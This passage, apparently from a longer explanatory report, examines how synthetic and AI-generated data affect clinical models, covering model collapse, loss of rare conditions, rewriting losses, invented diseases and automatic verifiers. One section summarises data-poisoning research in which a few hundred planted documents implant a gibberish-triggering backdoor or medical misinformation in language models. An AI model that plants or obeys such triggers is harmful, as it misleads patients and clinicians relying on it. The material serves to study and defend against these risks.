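The excluded 1% of the hospital's 10,000 records would be 100 records. Each of the 39 patients who really have the rare disease shares it with only 38 others, so at least 62 of that patient's 100 nearest neighbours do not have it. If the disease looks very different from common illnesses, all 39 would probably fall into the excluded group. The mislabelled record lies among patients with common illnesses, so BRIDGE would not choose it either. The error would not multiply, but the rare disease would get no extra examples.

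## Do rare conditions fare worst in generated clinical data?

When models generate whole records, not just labels, to train their successors, model collapse can occur over several generations. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, models lose information about the tails of the original distribution, its least common cases. In late collapse, their output has little in common with the original data and usually varies much less.

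### Why rare cases disappear first

Chance can remove rare cases even if the models make no mistakes. Suppose a generator produces each kind of patient, on average, as often as it appears in the hospital's 10,000 records. It writes 10,000 new records, a second generator learns only from those, and so on. If a kind of patient appears once in the original records, each new record has a 1 in 10,000 chance of describing it, so the chance that none does is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If that happens, later generators have no examples of that kind of patient to learn from.

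The table shows the chance that a kind of patient has disappeared after one, four and ten generations.

| Kind of patient | Original records | After 1 | After 4 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of a kind | 1 | 37% | 69% | 84% |
| Small subtype | 3 | 5% | 33% | 60% |
| Whole rare class | 40 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.1% |

The rare class would almost certainly survive ten generations, but many of its unusual forms would not. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if the process goes on long enough, only one kind of record remains. The chance that a given kind is the last one left equals its share of the original data, so the chance that the last one belongs to the rare class is 0.4%.

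The hospital's mislabelled record also appears only once, so it has the same 84% chance of vanishing within ten generations as a correct but equally rare record. In the other 16% of cases, it has become about six records on average.

Real generators also have their own biases. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a network may be too inflexible to represent the data, or its training procedure may favour some solutions over others. Language models usually generate text with settings that favour likely words, which makes rare findings even rarer. If a finding appeared in each generation's output only 80% as often as in its training data, its share would fall to 41% of the original after four generations.

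### Replacing real data or adding to it

The damage depends heavily on whether the old data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models, starting with simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model wrote new stories to train the next. Error on held-out stories rose from model to model when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the team added them to all the earlier ones. Error under replacement also grew faster when the models favoured likely words more strongly.

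A simple case shows why. Suppose each model is a linear regression, and each adds a batch of synthetic records as large as the original data set. Let e₁ be the first model's error, caused by noise in the real data, and let e₂ and e₃ be the new random errors introduced by the second and third batches. If each batch replaces the last, the third model's error is e₁ + e₂ + e₃. If the batches accumulate, it is:

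e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3

Each new batch is a smaller part of the total, so its random error counts for less. The average squared error grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, a sum that never exceeds 1.65. The table compares this with two other policies, with the first model's squared error set to 1.

| Models in the series | Replace with an equal batch | Replace with ever larger batches | Keep everything and add |
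|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

However, e₁ keeps its full weight no matter how many batches the developer adds, because the synthetic records repeat the error in the original data. Accumulation limits new mistakes, but it would not correct the errors caused by the hospital's mislabelled record.

The formula also describes average error, which can hide the loss of rare cases. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same comparison on models that generate pictures of faces. With accumulated data, the pictures still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. They also cite an earlier experiment, with a different kind of model and far less data, in which quality fell quickly even though data accumulated. A rare domain is closer to that experiment than to one with a large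 collection of stories.

Later work adds further qualifications. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulation can still leave a model worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

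These results conflict less than they seem, because researchers define "collapse" differently, and a model that stops improving has collapsed under only some of the definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in average error to the disappearance of rare cases. They argue that the most catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, but they regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat.

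### Four generations of radiology reports

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested what happens when generated clinical data completely replaces real data. They trained GPT-2 on 216,307 chest X-ray reports and had it write the same number. Then they trained a fresh copy of the original GPT-2 on only the generated reports, and repeated the process up to a fourth generation. Because every generation started from the same network, any decline must have come from the training data.

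The vocabulary shrank from 12,078 different words to about 200, and 95% of the fourth generation's reports followed one narrow template. Masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample the team examined. Pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, the most common diagnoses, made up most of what remained.

Chance alone cannot explain losses on this scale, because a finding in 1% of the reports would appear more than 2,000 times in each generation, far too often to vanish in four rounds. The main cause was probably the generators' bias. When writing reports, the models picked each next word from the 50 most likely options and favoured the most likely among those. The team did not vary these settings, so the experiment cannot show how much of the loss they caused.

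An X-ray image generator showed a similar pattern. Three conditions that each appeared in more than half of the original images remained common, while pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) became much less common. The share of male patients rose from 53% to 70% over four generations. With 5,534 images per generation, chance would typically move that share by only one or two points, so the rise also suggests a biased generator.

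In a third experiment, rarity mattered less. The team used a model that writes reports from X-rays. Every generation received the same 9,781 real images but learned from reports written by the previous generation. The rate of false reassurance, in which a report states no acute findings although the patient has a serious one, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The average detection rate for five serious findings fell from 80% to 8%. Detection of fluid around the lungs, a common finding, also fell, from 83% to almost zero.

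The paper's figures for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, are hard to reconcile. Detection falls from 82% to 30% in one analysis, but in another the share of images in which the model reports the condition rises from 34.2% to 95.2%. The same 95.2% of reports described the image as normal, so the second analysis may have counted the phrase "no pneumothorax" as a detection.

A model can lose medical knowledge even as its vocabulary grows. When He and colleagues repeated the text experiment with Qwen3-8B, a newer and much larger model, on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients, the vocabulary grew from 11,195 to 37,456 words. Many of the added words were irrelevant to medicine, and the frequency of terms for the different types of glaucoma fell by 78.5%. A developer who monitored only vocabulary would have thought the notes were becoming more varied.

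Two physicians then edited 100 generated discharge summaries, four versions for each of 25 patients, until they were clinically acceptable. They did not know which model generation had written each one. The first model had learned from real summaries, yet its text needed changes amounting to 56.8% of its length. The figure was 65.4% for the second model and averaged 87.6% for the third and fourth. The physicians kept 59% of the first model's text and less than 22% of the text from the last two. Quality clearly declined, but the first model's text was already poor, and the comparison did not separate rare conditions from common ones.

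### How well does real data protect against collapse?

He and colleagues tested three remedies on a smaller set of 5,000 reports per generation. They mixed in real reports, generated more synthetic ones, or filtered the mixture. The table shows the results for the fourth generation. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The original model scored about 5.4 on real reports.

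| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports | Different words in generated reports |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 211.5 | 62 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real | 8.2 | 43 |
| 25% real, filtered | 8.1 | 93 |
| 50% real | 6.8 | – |
| 75% real | 6.2 | – |

Replacing a quarter of the synthetic reports with real ones nearly restored the model's ability to predict real text. But the reports it generated used only 43 different words, fewer than with no real data. A model can therefore score well on real text while its output remains extremely repetitive, and the next generation learns from that output.

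Generating more synthetic reports did not help. The theory for linear models predicts that larger synthetic batches slow the growth of error, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues observed this in their language models. Here, perplexity was higher with more data, but the figure of 211.5 has a spread of 209, so the difference may be noise.

The filter compared each synthetic report with real ones and kept the three quarters that were most similar. It also favoured unusual real reports, which may be why the vocabulary more than doubled. However, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that filtering by similarity to real data speeds up collapse when the local reference data are incomplete, because the filter removes rare cases that the reference lacks. Their example is groups of hospitals that cannot pool their records. As a partial remedy,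 they build a shared reference from several sites without exchanging the raw data.

He and colleagues recommend that at least 50–75% of the data be real, but they did not report whether any of the remedies restored mentions of masses, nodules or fractures in the text. Much less real data may be enough to maintain average performance. In an experiment on encyclopedia articles, Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation. A random 10% sample of the hospital's records would contain about four of its 40 rare ones.

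### How realistic is total replacement?

Developers rarely throw away all their real data. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the training sets of leading models have grown from one version to the next and combine real and synthetic text. Hospitals also keep old records and continue to see new patients. As He and colleagues acknowledge, they studied an accelerated process, and contamination may be slower in practice. Their experiment therefore shows what can happen in a closed loop, but not how quickly hospital records will deteriorate.

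But generated records can almost completely replace real ones within a rare class, even if the full data set contains plenty of real records. Suppose the hospital balances its classes with 9,920 generated rare records. Half of the full data set is still real, which meets the lower end of the recommended range, but only 40 of the 9,960 records in the rare class are real, or 0.4%. In the Spanish study of suicidal behaviour, all of the final classifier's training examples of non-suicidal patients were generated notes. If a developer later trains a new generator on such data, only the rare class will go through something close to He's experiment.

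Adding real data in every generation does not always preserve a rare class. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained small generators on 128 examples per round, mixing fresh real examples with the previous model's output and adding random noise to some of that output. In one test, the "real" data was itself artificial. The rare class made up 5% of it, and 40 of the 128 examples in each round came from it. After six rounds, the most typical part of the rare class had fallen below half of its proper share in 26% of trials. Concentrating the same amount of noise in a quarter of the synthetic examples raised this to 52%.

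The size of the rare class was a poor indicator of how well its typical examples survived. In a related test on small pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. Noise pushes some common examples across the boundary into the rare class while scattering the typical rare examples. A hospital that only counted its generated rare cases could miss this loss. The experiments used simple data, so they do not show how often this happens with patient records.

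### One rewrite affects rare and common conditions alike

Many hospitals now use language models to summarise or reformat real reports, which alters the data much less than generating records from nothing. In *The Slop Paradox*, Ansari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 450 chest X-ray reports in three ways: as a summary for the patient's record, in a standard format for training software, and as a teaching example. Ansari then used a program to count how many medical terms from each original report remained.

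The summaries lost 51.4% of the terms, the standardised reports 26.8%, and the teaching cases 29.3%. Ninety-four originals expressed uncertainty with phrases such as "cannot exclude", and their summaries lost 43.7% of this wording. These figures may overstate the loss of meaning, because the program counts a term as lost if the model replaces it with a synonym.

Ansari had expected reports of rare conditions to fare worst. The study compared 150 reports that mentioned a rare condition with 150 that mentioned only common ones, using three measures for each type of rewrite. None of the nine differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The summaries dropped 48.1% of the terms in reports of rare conditions and 52.2% of those in reports of common conditions.

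Rewriting reports and repeatedly retraining models on generated ones can affect rare diseases differently. When a model rewrites a report about a rare disease, the original is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned about the disease in training, and 150 such reports produce 150 rewritten ones. A model that generates reports without a source has to reproduce both the disease and its frequency from its training, and any shortfall carries over to the next model trained on those reports.

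The comparison also has limits, which Ansari partly acknowledges. Reports in the rare group could mention common conditions too, which blurs the contrast. The main measure covers all the medical terms in a report, so it doesn't show whether the rare diagnosis itself was preserved. The original reports were also short, averaging 41 words, and longer records might give different results.

Even an equal rate of loss can damage the data on a rare condition more. Suppose each mention of a detail independently has a 48% chance of disappearing. A detail recorded in only three of the hospital's rare cases then has an 11% chance (0.48³) of vanishing from the data completely, while one recorded in 300 common cases will almost certainly survive in about half of them. Ansari did not train a model on the rewritten reports, so the study doesn't show whether such losses would affect diagnosis.

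### Answering medical questions after repeated training

A decline over several generations could come from repeated training itself, whatever the data. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested this with a control group in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*. They trained two small language models on 5,000 biomedical research questions, each with a passage from the research. In one condition, each new generation trained on the previous generation's answers, while in the control condition every generation trained on the same human-written answers. Each generation continued training from the previous model, whereas He's models started afresh each time.

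The researchers tested the models on 1,000 other questions. One measure, disease F1, compares the diseases named in a model's answer with those in the reference answer and penalises omissions and additions. Over three rounds of training on generated answers, disease F1 fell by 0.134 for the larger model, which has 3 billion parameters, and by 0.101 for the smaller one. With human answers, it rose by 0.010 for the larger model and fell by 0.009 for the smaller one.

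The larger model's answers also grew from 42 to 60 words on average, and a growing share of the diseases and chemicals they named did not appear in the passage. The control answers became slightly shorter and stayed closer to the passage. But the smaller model's perplexity rose about as much in the control condition as in the other condition, so repeated training probably explains that rise.

The team ran each experimental condition with only two seeds (random starting points for training), although the main differences went in the same direction with both. F1 also requires exact wording, so a correct synonym counts as an error. The results show that generated answers caused harm that human answers did not, but they do not show whether the harm was greater for rare diseases, because the researchers did not separate diseases by frequency.

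### Invented records and predictions that barely change

*Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data on Prognostic Machine Learning Models* (Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues, 2025) reports a more reassuring result for tables of patient records. The researchers created 6,354 training sets from 12 large health databases, generated synthetic versions with seven methods, and trained prediction models on the synthetic data. In the median synthetic table, 99.1% of the records were hallucinations, but the hallucination rate usually had no detectable effect on how well the models predicted outcomes for real patients. In the worst case, raising the share of hallucinated records from 0% to 100% would lower the AUC by about 0.02.

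The study's definition of a hallucination explains much of this. A synthetic record counts as one if no one in the full database has exactly the same combination of values. A table with 20 yes-or-no columns allows more than a million combinations, so a plausible new patient will often match nobody. That patient would then count as a hallucination, just as a woman with prostate cancer would. The 99.1% rate is therefore a poor measure of how many records are medically impossible.

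Models trained on synthetic data still scored lower than those trained on real data. On California hospital discharges, for example, a tree-based model typically scored 0.810 when trained on real data and 0.666 when trained on synthetic data. A neural network's score fell much less, from 0.854 to 0.824. The hallucination rate did not explain how much the scores fell. Pilgram and colleagues could estimate the rate's effect only for databases in which it varied enough, which left about a fifth of the generators they had trained.

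They suggest that false records about very rare categories do little harm because few new patients belong to them. That holds for average performance, but the study did not measure accuracy for the patients in those categories. Suppose a rare disease accounts for 40 of 2,000 patients with a bad outcome, and false records reduce the AUC for those 40 from 0.9 to the chance level of 0.5. The overall AUC would fall by only 0.008.

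## How few wrong sources can mislead a model?

The hospital can read all 40 of its rare records. If it uses a language model to write more, it also relies on the model's training text, which is far too much for anyone to read. Much of that text comes from the web, and some of it is wrong. For a common disease, correct pages usually far outnumber wrong ones, but a rare disease may have only a handful of pages of any kind. The risk for a rare disease depends partly on whether misleading a model takes a fixed number of wrong documents or a fixed share of the training data.

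### Number or share

Researchers test this by planting false or harmful documents in training data, which they call data poisoning. Earlier studies assumed an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption they would be harder to mislead.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents needed to corrupt a model barely changes with the model's size. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text. The documents trained the models to produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase, called a trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times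 more clean text than the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

In that comparison, the larger models were also trained on more clean text. Larger models learn more from each example, so their size might have offset the dilution. The team therefore also trained the two smallest models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the trigger worked about equally well each time. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference in fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on selected examples.

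Larger models may be easier to mislead. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from small amounts of bad data. But an attack's success can depend on the share of planted examples rather than their number, as it did for a different kind of attack described in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*.

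It is also unclear how long a planted trigger lasts. In a related experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger. They did not test whether a trigger planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. They describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

### A trigger and an ordinary error

A trigger phrase is unusually easy to teach because no other training data contradicts it. The phrase appears only in the planted documents, which all link it to the same behaviour. Even a billion more clean pages would not link it to anything else. The hospital's mislabelled record, by contrast, is outnumbered by 30 correctly labelled records that look just like it.

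For ordinary errors, the most relevant figure is probably the share of wrong documents among those on the same subject. If 250 documents falsely say that a disease causes deafness and 200,000 describe its symptoms correctly, a model has plenty of evidence against the claim. If only ten other documents mention the disease, the model has almost none. Wrong documents can therefore make up a large share of those on a subject even when they are a negligible share of all the training data.

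Ordinary facts also seem to need more repetition than triggers do. In the trivia test by Kandpal and colleagues, 10 relevant training documents were rarely enough for a model to answer a question correctly, and it did much better with thousands. The comparison is rough, because current models recall more and answering a question is harder than reacting to a fixed phrase. But training does not distinguish false statements from true ones, so a false claim probably needs about as much repetition as a true one.

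The two kinds of error also differ in how easy they are to find. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, models behaved normally unless the exact trigger was present, and similar phrases rarely had the same effect, so an ordinary test would miss the problem. A false claim that a model has learned about a disease can affect its answer to any question about that disease, however it is worded. A specialist who asks has a good chance of noticing the error, but few specialists are likely to ask about a rare disease.

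After balancing, the hospital's wrong record appears 249 times, almost matching the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed. This is a coincidence. Their documents were not copies of one another, and they were training language models to react to a phrase, while the hospital is training a model to classify patients. But the comparison does show how much work amplification can save. Someone who wants 250 false documents on the web has to write and publish them, whereas a developer can accidentally generate almost as many false cases from one wrong seed.

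Such cases would also all repeat the same mistake, while the faulty reasoning that self-training seems to tolerate probably varies between answers.

### Small doses of medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to an ordinary medical error, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They planted false medical articles in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. According to TechSpot, they picked 20 topics in each of three fields (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications), then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one field with misinformation written by GPT-3.5. Models trained on the result produced more misinformation about the targeted topics. They also produced more harmful content about other medical subjects, whereas a trigger's effect does not spread this way.

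When the team cut misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. *Futurism's Poison the AI Well* quotes another result for the same percentage, in which replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) with about 2,000 false articles led to 4.8% more harmful content.

Both figures are hard to interpret without the error rate of a model trained on clean data. If they describe the same answers, the 4.8% could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. A relative increase of 4.8% to reach 7% would mean the clean model was already wrong about 6.7% of the time, so the false articles had little effect. A rise of 4.8 percentage points would mean the clean model was wrong only 2.2% of the time, so the articles roughly tripled the error rate. The figures may also measure different things, since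 an incorrect answer isn't always harmful.

More worrying for developers, the altered models did about as well as the unaltered ones on five standard medical benchmarks. Neither changing the prompts nor further training in following instructions repaired the altered models.

Alber and colleagues assumed that an attack's success depends on the share of false text in the training data. They estimated that a similar attack on a Llama 2 model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, 20 times as many for 20 times as much text. If success depends on the number of false articles instead, 2,000 might still be enough. The trigger experiments cannot settle this, because training data contains correct text that contradicts false medical claims but nothing that contradicts a trigger.

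None of the 60 topics was rare. The Pile contains over 14 million references to them, about 230,000 per topic on average. The table shows what share of the documents on a subject would be false if all the planted documents were about it, counting each reference as one document. Two columns use the document counts from the experiments. The other uses four, the number of documents researchers used to introduce an invented disease in 2024.

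| Correct documents on the subject | 4 false documents | 250 false documents | 2,000 false documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230,000 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 20% | 67% |
| 10 | 29% | 96% | 99.5% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These shares show why results from well-documented topics may understate the risk to rare ones. They are not the probability of a wrong answer, because a model's answer does not depend only on which claim appears in most documents.

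### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania to see whether language models would filter out false information. The disease was supposedly a darkening of the eyelids caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted before peer review) in early 2024.

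Anyone who read the preprints would have seen that they were fake. The lead author's name on one of them, *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), translates as "lying loser". In *Scientific American*'s *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that the text included an admission that the whole paper was made up and a thank-you to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

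In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that blue light caused it. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease, which makes the failure less surprising, but others were responses to descriptions of symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström says that in her conversations, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions, and mentioned bixonimania only after she ruled those out.

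The chatbots could have learned about the disease in training or found it by searching the web. Osmanovic Thunström mentions both routes but does not distinguish between them. The timing suggests a live search, at least for the earliest answers. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024, and Copilot, which was part of the Bing search engine, was describing the disease in April. Collecting training data, training a model and releasing it usually takes much longer. Later answers could have come from either source.

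How false information reaches a model matters because live search does not require repetition. A chatbot that looks up an unusual word needs to find only one page, and in this case every page about the disease was false. Four documents could therefore be enough to mislead it, even though 100 failed to plant a trigger in the training experiments.

The disease then appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal. In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, reported on 250 patients in India with dark circles around the eyes and found that the most severely affected spent more time looking at screens. They also described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light, and cited one of the fake preprints.

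Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. The journal article was a second, more respectable source, but it relied on the preprint, so like a copied record it added no new evidence.

*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting it. By then the experiment had become widely known, and several chatbots began to give corrected answers. So few pages covered the subject that a few news reports and an encyclopedia article outnumbered the false ones. An error about a real but obscure disease might go unnoticed and uncorrected for much longer.

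A developer trying to rebalance a data set could easily have multiplied this error, though nobody in this case was doing that. If a developer had asked a chatbot in 2024 for rare causes of dark eyelids and then had it write 30 cases of each, bixonimania could have ended up in the training data with as many cases as any real disease on the list. Chen and colleagues avoided this risk by taking their diseases from Orphanet.

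### A nonsense phrase in scientific papers

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is also meaningless, but apparently nobody invented it on purpose. A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper and reported it on an online forum in November 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. The publisher retracted the paper in 2024.

Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates fraudulent papers, suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a faulty scan. In a 1959 article, "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so a program that reads straight across the page would join them. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) also traces the phrase to scans of 1950s papers and adds a second cause. The Farsi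 words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019. Both explanations are plausible but unproven.

The evidence that language models learned the phrase is stronger. Snoswell and colleagues had several models continue excerpts from the original papers. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a test of GPT-3.5, completions with the phrase were 2.2 times as likely as the next most likely alternative. The error was still present in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

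This points to training rather than live search, because GPT-3 had no web access. By comparing what is publicly known about the models' training data, the researchers identified Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, as the most likely source. They could not confirm this, partly because developers do not publish the details of their training data. It is also unclear how many copies of the phrase the archive held when OpenAI collected the data, so we cannot tell from this case how much repetition was needed.

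The correct phrase must be far more common in any large collection of scientific text. The error probably survived because the excerpts, much like a trigger, gave the models a narrow context in which few other phrases were likely. The test therefore does not show that a model would use the wrong phrase when answering an ordinary question about microscopes.

By April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers, and it had become more frequent in the 2020s. Researchers who used chatbots to write or translate may have contributed to this, but they cannot explain the papers from 2017 and 2019, which came out before GPT-3. Fraud is another possible cause. The paper that the Russian chemist spotted matched a Telegram advertisement selling places on its author list. Businesses that sell fake papers often reuse text, so the phrase could have spread between papers without a language model.

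Human review did not reliably stop the phrase. Retraction Watch reports that when it appeared in an Elsevier journal in 2024, the publisher defended it as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction. It would be simple to search training data for the phrase and remove it, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also remove articles that explain the mistake.

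### Wikipedia in small languages

In a language with few speakers, every subject may be thinly documented. Wikipedia is sometimes the largest source of online text in such a language, according to MIT Technology Review (2025), so translation systems and chatbots may learn much of the language from it. Volunteers on the Wikipedia editions in four African languages told the magazine that between 40% and 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. In Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, the magazine estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained such text.

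These shares are far larger than the fractions of a percent in the poisoning experiments. The African figures are volunteers' estimates, and none of the shares measures errors directly, because a machine translation can be correct. But systems that translate a language badly tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the errors on different pages may well match.

Errors would reach models here through training. A translation system produces text, volunteers or visitors paste it into Wikipedia, and developers collect it to train the next system. This would be an unintentional loop of the kind that causes model collapse. By the volunteers' estimates, some of these editions may have a smaller share of real data than He and colleagues recommend. However, the figures describe the pages rather than the models trained on them. Measuring the harm would require comparing systems trained with and without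 the machine-translated articles.

Wikipedia's editors can catch such errors when enough people are editing. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes a non-profit organisation that pays contributors to translate articles with the help of language models. Editors noticed that some translations had introduced errors, including in a draft about a French noble family. In an edition with only a few active volunteers, nobody may have time to compare a translation with its original, and readers may have no other reference work in their language to check it against.

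## How many errors do automatic checks catch?

Developers who generate thousands of examples usually use an automatic check, called a verifier, to accept or reject each one for training. The verifier may be a program, a model or a search for supporting evidence.

In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can often check model-generated answers. It can compare a completed Sudoku with the rules without knowing the solution, run tests on generated code, or compare a final number with the correct one.

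A free-text diagnosis is much harder to check. *MedZERO* (2026), which describes a medical model that trains on its own questions, points out that correct answers can differ in wording, that no program can execute a step of medical reasoning, and that the answer often depends on outside evidence. Deciding whether "acute liver failure" and "massive hepatic necrosis" are the same answer takes medical knowledge. Because a generated patient doesn't exist, no doctor can order a genetic test to check the diagnosis. A verifier can only compare the record with its source, with published evidence or with a model's answer.

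### The error rate after filtering

Suppose a model generates 1,000 examples, of which 200 are wrong. A verifier passes 99% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, so it accepts 792 right examples and 100 wrong ones. The error rate falls from 20% to 100/892, or about 11%. If the verifier instead passes 90% of the wrong examples, it accepts 180 of them, and the error rate is still 18.5%.

In general, let e be the share of generated examples that are wrong, w the share of wrong examples that pass, and r the share of right examples that pass. Then:

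error rate after filtering = e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

The table applies this to three starting error rates, with r at 99%.

| Wrong examples that pass | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11.2% | 25.2% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 18.5% | 37.7% |

The share of correct examples that pass, r, has much less effect on the final error rate. Lowering r from 99% to 80% in the first example raises the error rate only from 11.2% to 13.5%. A high r is not evidence that a verifier catches errors, since a verifier that accepts everything has an r of 100%.

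A second verifier helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also passes half of the wrong examples, but independently of the first, the error rate falls from 11.2% to 6.0%. If it passes exactly the same examples, the rate stays at 11.2%.

### When filtering prevents collapse

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* that generated data often contain enough good examples, but that these are hard to find. They trained a small network to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20% of the matrices. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60% of the matrices, but the candidate it assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19%.

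They also prove a theorem about a simple classifier trained only on generated labels that have passed a verifier. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfect if the generator's error rate is below a threshold:

threshold = 1 / (1 + w/r)

A model trained on the accepted labels learns the exact opposite of the truth if more than half of them are wrong. With a verifier that passes 99% of right labels and 50% of wrong ones, this happens when more than 66% of the labels are wrong before checking. Even if the verifier passes 90% of the wrong labels, the threshold is 52%, so an imperfect verifier can be enough to prevent collapse.

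The theorem assumes that the two classes are equally common and that the verifier judges each example independently. It also concerns the overall error rate, whereas the errors from a mislabelled seed are concentrated in one kind of patient. In the self-training example, the first model falsely labelled all 310 unlabelled patients who resembled the mislabelled one as rare cases. If a verifier rejected half of those labels, 156 of the 186 matching records would still carry the rare label, and the next model's risk estimate would be 84% instead of 91%. The estimate would fall below 50% only if the verifier rejected more than nine in ten of the false labels.

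A verifier can also be biased. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies this for linear regression when a model is retrained repeatedly on filtered data. Whether filtering helps in the short term depends on the verifier's bias and selectivity, and on how much synthetic data the developer generates.

Suppose a blood value averages 7 in patients with the rare disease and ranges from 5 to 9, but the verifier's estimate of the average is about 6 and it accepts only values from 5 to 7. The accepted records vary less than real ones, which makes estimates from a small sample steadier, although their average is too low. More data would reduce the random variation anyway, but not the bias. If the next generator were trained on the accepted records, it would start with the same bias.

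### Verifiers with the same blind spots

The value of w depends on where the errors come from. A generator that has wrongly learned that a disease causes deafness will produce examples of deaf patients, and a verifier that has learned the same error will accept them. Shared errors are most likely when the generator and verifier are the same model or closely related ones.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 models on nine sets of problems with known answers. It measured verifier gain, which is how much filtering lowers the error rate. In the hospital-sized example above, the gain would be 8.8 percentage points if half of the wrong examples passed the filter and 1.5 points if 90% did.

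Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of unrelated ones. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models. One possible reason is that newer models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family, compared with 1–2% for two older families. Checking helped more in mathematics and logic than in factual subjects, so it may help less in medicine.

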